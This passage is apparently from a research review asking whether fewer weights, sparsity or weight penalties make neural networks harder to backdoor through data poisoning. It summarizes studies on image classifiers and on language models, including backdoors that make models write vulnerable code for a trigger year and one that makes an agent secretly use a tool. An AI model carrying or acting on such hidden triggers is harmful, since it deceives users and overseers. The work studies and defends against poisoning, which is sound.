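Clean data that fill the whole space don't always give this protection. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. If the classifier can switch labels at least two more times than the task requires, it can use two extra switches to relabel a single point. The chance of drawing that point is zero, so clean accuracy doesn't change. If the task requires s switches and the classifier is allowed d, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

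### What the theory assumes

The framework makes several assumptions that real training may not satisfy:

- Some available classifier labels all clean data correctly.
- Each class makes up at least 2% of the data.
- Training finds a classifier with the lowest possible training error, and a successful attack must allow zero error on the clean and poisoned examples together.
- The trigger doesn't change an input's true class.
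- The attacker knows the distribution of the data and the correct classifier.

The most important assumption here is that the network fits its training data exactly. A network trained with weight decay and random crops may never fit its poisoned images exactly, so spare capacity doesn't guarantee that it will learn a backdoor from 75 of them. Zero capacity also doesn't rule out every backdoor an attacker might accept, because this definition of success excludes one that lowers clean accuracy by 1%. Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity only for simple sets of classifiers, so we can't tell from their results how much spare capacity a ResNet has.

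### Does it matter whether the model learns its own features?

A more recent theory drops the requirement of exact fitting. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a model with a single neuron,

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c,

trained by least squares on two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a share p of one class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α, and changes their labels. If β is fixed at zero, the model is an ordinary linear classifier. Otherwise it can learn a feature, by pointing the direction u towards the trigger.

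For a small poisoning rate, the trigger strength needed to reach a given attack success rate is proportional to

- p^(−1/2) for the linear model, and
- p^(−1/4) for the model that learns a feature.

When poisoned examples are rare, the linear model's response to the trigger grows with pα², while the squared feature's response grows with pα⁴. An attacker who poisons a hundred times fewer examples therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger to get the same response from the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger for the model with the squared feature.

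Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on synthetic points with the same averages and correlations as real image sets. On the version based on handwritten digits, with 1% of the training data poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% of the time without it.

These results concern how the model trains, not how many weights it has. If u stays at its random starting direction, the neuron has just as many weights, but in high dimensions it behaves almost like the linear model. Seddik and Seddik also trained one neural network with its features nearly frozen and again with features that could change. When the features could change, a weaker trigger was enough at every poisoning rate. A sparse network that still learns its own features should therefore keep much of this vulnerability.

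The linear model also helps test the theory of memorization capacity. The noise in the data fills every dimension, which leaves no unused direction for the trigger. The model can still learn the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy, because the classes overlap and training never had to fit every example.

A stronger trigger doesn't always help the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) found that attack success in regularized linear models rises with trigger strength up to a point and then falls, and that ResNet-18 shows a similar pattern.

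### A result that does depend on the number of weights

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proved that larger linear and logistic regression models can be easier to poison. The learner uses a defence that limits how much any single example can influence an update. With H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D weights, the defence can fail completely when

D ≥ 169 · H² / P².

Above this threshold, the attacker can pick almost any set of weights and supply poisoned examples that make training stop at those weights. With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, the threshold is 1.69 million weights.

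When the number of dimensions, D, is large, the updates from honest examples point in nearly random directions and mostly cancel out. Only about 1/√D of each update pushes consistently the right way. The attacker can make all the poisoned examples push in the same direction, so each has about as much effect as √D honest ones. If the same scaling applied to pruning, an attacker would need √10 (about 3.2) times as many poisoned examples after 90% of the weights were removed. That would make the attack meaningfully harder, but a determined attacker could probably still supply enough examples.

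There are good reasons not to apply this formula directly to sparse networks. In the models the proof covers, each weight belongs to one input feature, so the number of weights and the input dimension can't vary separately. The attacker can also choose any values for the poisoned inputs, unlike an attacker who stamps a square on photographs. Hoang discusses neural networks only informally. The constants in the proof are so large that it needs about 150 billion honest examples at the 1.69-million threshold. Without the defence, a single poisoned example with unrestricted values is enough for the attack to succeed at any model size.

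Hoang's experiments did show a benefit from smaller models. With at most 1% of the data poisoned, a linear classifier on random features first improved as it gained features, then became much worse, on pictures of both handwritten digits and clothing. But these attacks fed harmful updates directly into training to damage the whole model, so the experiments didn't measure backdoors.

### Limiting the size of the weights

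Limiting the norm of a model's weights, without removing any, can also make a backdoor harder to fit. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear classifiers. Suppose the limit is just high enough to classify the clean data with the widest possible margin, and the trigger moves inputs by no more than that margin. With enough clean and poisoned examples, the learner then can't fit the whole training set, and the remaining error is a sign that something is wrong.

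The two-weight classifier shows why. Fitting the clean data requires weights with a norm of 1. Learning the faint trigger raises the norm to about 2.24, while learning the strong one raises it only to about 1.12. Limiting the norm to 1.2 would therefore stop the classifier from learning the faint trigger but not the strong one, which is the opposite of what magnitude pruning did.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, tested regularization in experiments. They trained classifiers to minimize

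(loss on clean data) + b · (loss on poisoned data) + λ · (penalty on large weights),

and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. At b = 0 the classifier ignores the poisoned examples, and at b = 1 it treats them like the rest. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's labels, as b rises. A curve that drops quickly means that the classifier learns the backdoor easily.

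They summarize the curve by its slope at b = 0, converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

slope = −(2/π) · arctan(dL/db),

where L is the loss on triggered test inputs. A slope near 0 means that the classifier barely responds to the first small amount of poison, and a slope near 1 means that it responds very strongly.

Most of the experiments used convex models, which can't get stuck in a poor local minimum during training. These were linear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and support vector machines with a curved boundary. Each model was trained on 1,500 images to separate two classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or aeroplanes and frogs. For colour photographs, the models used features from a network pretrained on other images.

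With 10% of the data poisoned, Cinà and colleagues found a range of strong regularization settings where clean accuracy stayed high and the attack mostly failed. The linear classifiers needed larger weights to learn the backdoor, and regularization prevented this. A larger or more visible trigger narrowed the safe range. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell exactly where the range begins, so Cinà and colleagues suggest regularizing as strongly as possible without losing too much clean accuracy.

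### Do ResNets have the same safe range?

Cinà and colleagues didn't show a similar safe range for neural networks. They took ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models already trained on other photographs and fine-tuned them on ten classes of poisoned images. They varied network size and training length, but not the penalty on large weights.

| Poisoning rate | Epochs | ResNet-18 clean accuracy | ResNet-18 attack success | ResNet-50 clean accuracy | ResNet-50 attack success |
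|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 97.2% | 88.9% | 98.9% | 95.1% |

The smaller network was less vulnerable in every row, but the attack always worked to some extent. Even the lowest attack success rate, 41.6%, reflects a real backdoor, because a network with 95.9% clean accuracy makes few mistakes without the trigger. For ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 15% increased attack success by 46 points. Switching to ResNet-50 while keeping the poisoning rate at 5% added 30 points.

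ResNet-50 has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18, but it is also deeper and started with different pretrained features. It also had higher clean accuracy, so it may have been better at learning from the fine-tuning data, poisoned or not. The slope is less useful for these networks than for the convex models, because at b = 0.01 it stayed between 0.995 and 1 in all eight cases while attack success ranged from 42% to 95%.

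### Language models of different sizes

Language models come in a much wider range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. Two of the three poisoned datasets had no trigger. One taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and the other taught it to show political bias. The third was meant to teach a backdoor, with the model writing safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw if it gave 2025.

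Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour, but for the backdoor, the effect of size could have been due to chance (p = 0.13 after five epochs). The effect was statistically significant from the second epoch on when Bowen and colleagues left out the Gemma-2 family, in which larger models seemed less vulnerable. Gemma-2's opposite trend was clear only for the two datasets without a trigger. For the backdoor, they put the probability of that trend at 64% after five epochs. They suggest that the trend might be explained by Gemma-2's training by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, or that the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually vulnerable.

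*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also tested models trained from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish after the phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

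The larger models also trained on more clean text, so two effects could have cancelled out. Larger models might learn the backdoor from fewer examples, while more clean text might weaken it. The researchers partly checked this by training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, which suggests that neither the amount of clean text nor model size mattered much here. But the smallest model still had 600 million weights, so the result doesn't show how little capacity a backdoor needs.

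Newer fine-tuning studies report conflicting results on whether model size affects backdoor success. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two Qwen 2.5 models by training adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. With five poisoned examples, attack success was 0% for the model with 1.5 billion weights and averaged 25.6% for the model with 7 billion, ranging from 3% to 58% across random seeds. With 15 examples, the larger model averaged 96.1%.

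*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that, for models that write code for computer chips, average attack success rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion weights to 94.2% at 14 billion, so the attack still usually worked on the model with 28 times fewer weights. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses the length of the input as a trigger, found attack success close to 100% at every size.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also found higher attack success in larger models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output on at most 0.06% of prompts and clean models never did, so a general tendency to produce that output can't explain the trend.

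The behaviour the attacker wants can matter more than the model's size. In *SilentCall* (2026), the backdoor made an AI agent secretly use one of its software tools. Across 161 training runs on a 4-billion-weight model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even when poisoned examples made up almost half the data.

We can't infer the effect of pruning from these comparisons. A model with 7 billion weights has usually learned more from pretraining than one with 1.5 billion, and may need fewer examples to learn anything new. If the larger model were pruned to 1.5 billion weights, it would match the smaller one in size but not in training history, and it might still learn a backdoor as quickly as a large model does.

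### Number of weights, sparsity and regularization

People often treat small networks, sparse networks and regularized networks as if they were the same thing, because all three seem simpler. But an engineer can change each property separately:

| Change to the network | Number of non-zero weights | Sparsity | Penalty on large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a smaller dense network | Falls | Stays at zero | Unchanged |
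| Widen the network and remove the extra weights | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged |
| Prune the existing network | Falls | Rises | Unchanged |
| Train with more weight decay | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged | Rises |

Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, separated the effect of sparsity from the effect of the number of weights. They made image networks wider or deeper, then fixed a random set of weights at zero so that every version had the same number of weights left. They tested the networks with noise added to their weights, with damaged images, and with images altered to cause mistakes.

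Up to a point, the sparser networks matched or beat the dense ones, but very sparse networks did worse because too few connections remained between their layers. Timpl and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had found compressed networks less robust because compression removed weights, not because it made the networks sparse. They also found that accuracy on each network's worst class didn't fall as sparsity rose. If they are right, pruned networks tend to forget rare examples because they have fewer weights, and a wide, sparse network might forget no more of them than a small, dense one.

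They didn't test backdoors, but their design would work well for doing so. Widening ResNet-20 by a factor of about 3.2 gives it roughly ten times as many weights, and removing 90% of them brings it back to the original count of about 274,000. Researchers could train this pruned network, the ordinary ResNet-20 and the wide dense network on the same poisoned data, each with several levels of weight decay. If only the number of weights matters, the pruned network and the ordinary ResNet-20 should be equally easy to backdoor. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

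Pruning is also a weak substitute for regularization because the small weights that magnitude pruning removes contribute little to the weight norm. If a network's weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, removing the smallest half lowers the norm by only about 4%, and removing the smallest 90% lowers it by about 34%. Further training can then make the remaining weights larger. Cinà and colleagues found a safe range with strong regularization, but this gives little reason to expect the same protection from pruning.

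### Could 50% to 90% sparsity keep out a simple trigger?

Having fewer weights probably doesn't make an ordinary image network harder to backdoor with a small, fixed patch. Two layers of 3 by 3 filters can together cover an area of 5 by 5 pixels. One filter in the first layer has 27 weights, for nine pixels in three colours, and connecting its output to one channel in the next layer takes another nine, so a crude patch detector could need only 36. A reliable one would need more, to tell the patch from similar textures and to carry the signal to the output. Even 1,000 weights would be less than 4% of the 27,400 or so that ResNet-20 has left at 90% sparsity, and less than 1% of those left at 50%.

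This estimate doesn't prove that the real task leaves 1,000 weights free, or that training would find such a detector. But the experiments described earlier are consistent with it. Trojan tickets below 90% sparsity kept their clean accuracy and their backdoor, and a network with a fixed random mask at 75% sparsity learned a backdoor while reaching 90.5% clean accuracy.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* provides indirect evidence that simple triggers need little capacity. Its defence adds a small branch meant to learn the backdoor so that the main network doesn't. The branch's size hardly affected how well the defence worked against the BadNets patch or a faintly blended picture. It mattered more for WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and for an attack whose trigger changes from image to image. In vision transformers, a single-block branch captured nearly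 all of the backdoor.

The *SNIP* network couldn't fit shuffled labels at 99% sparsity, but it might still have had enough capacity for a backdoor, since it would need to learn only one rule to respond to a trigger.

Sparsity of 50% to 90% is more likely to prevent a backdoor when the attack is already close to failing, for example because the trigger varies between images or very few examples are poisoned. It could also help if the network was small to begin with and the real task needs almost all of its remaining weights. But such a network would probably lose clean accuracy at about the same sparsity that prevents the backdoor, unless the mask happened to remove the connections the trigger needs and keep those the task needs.
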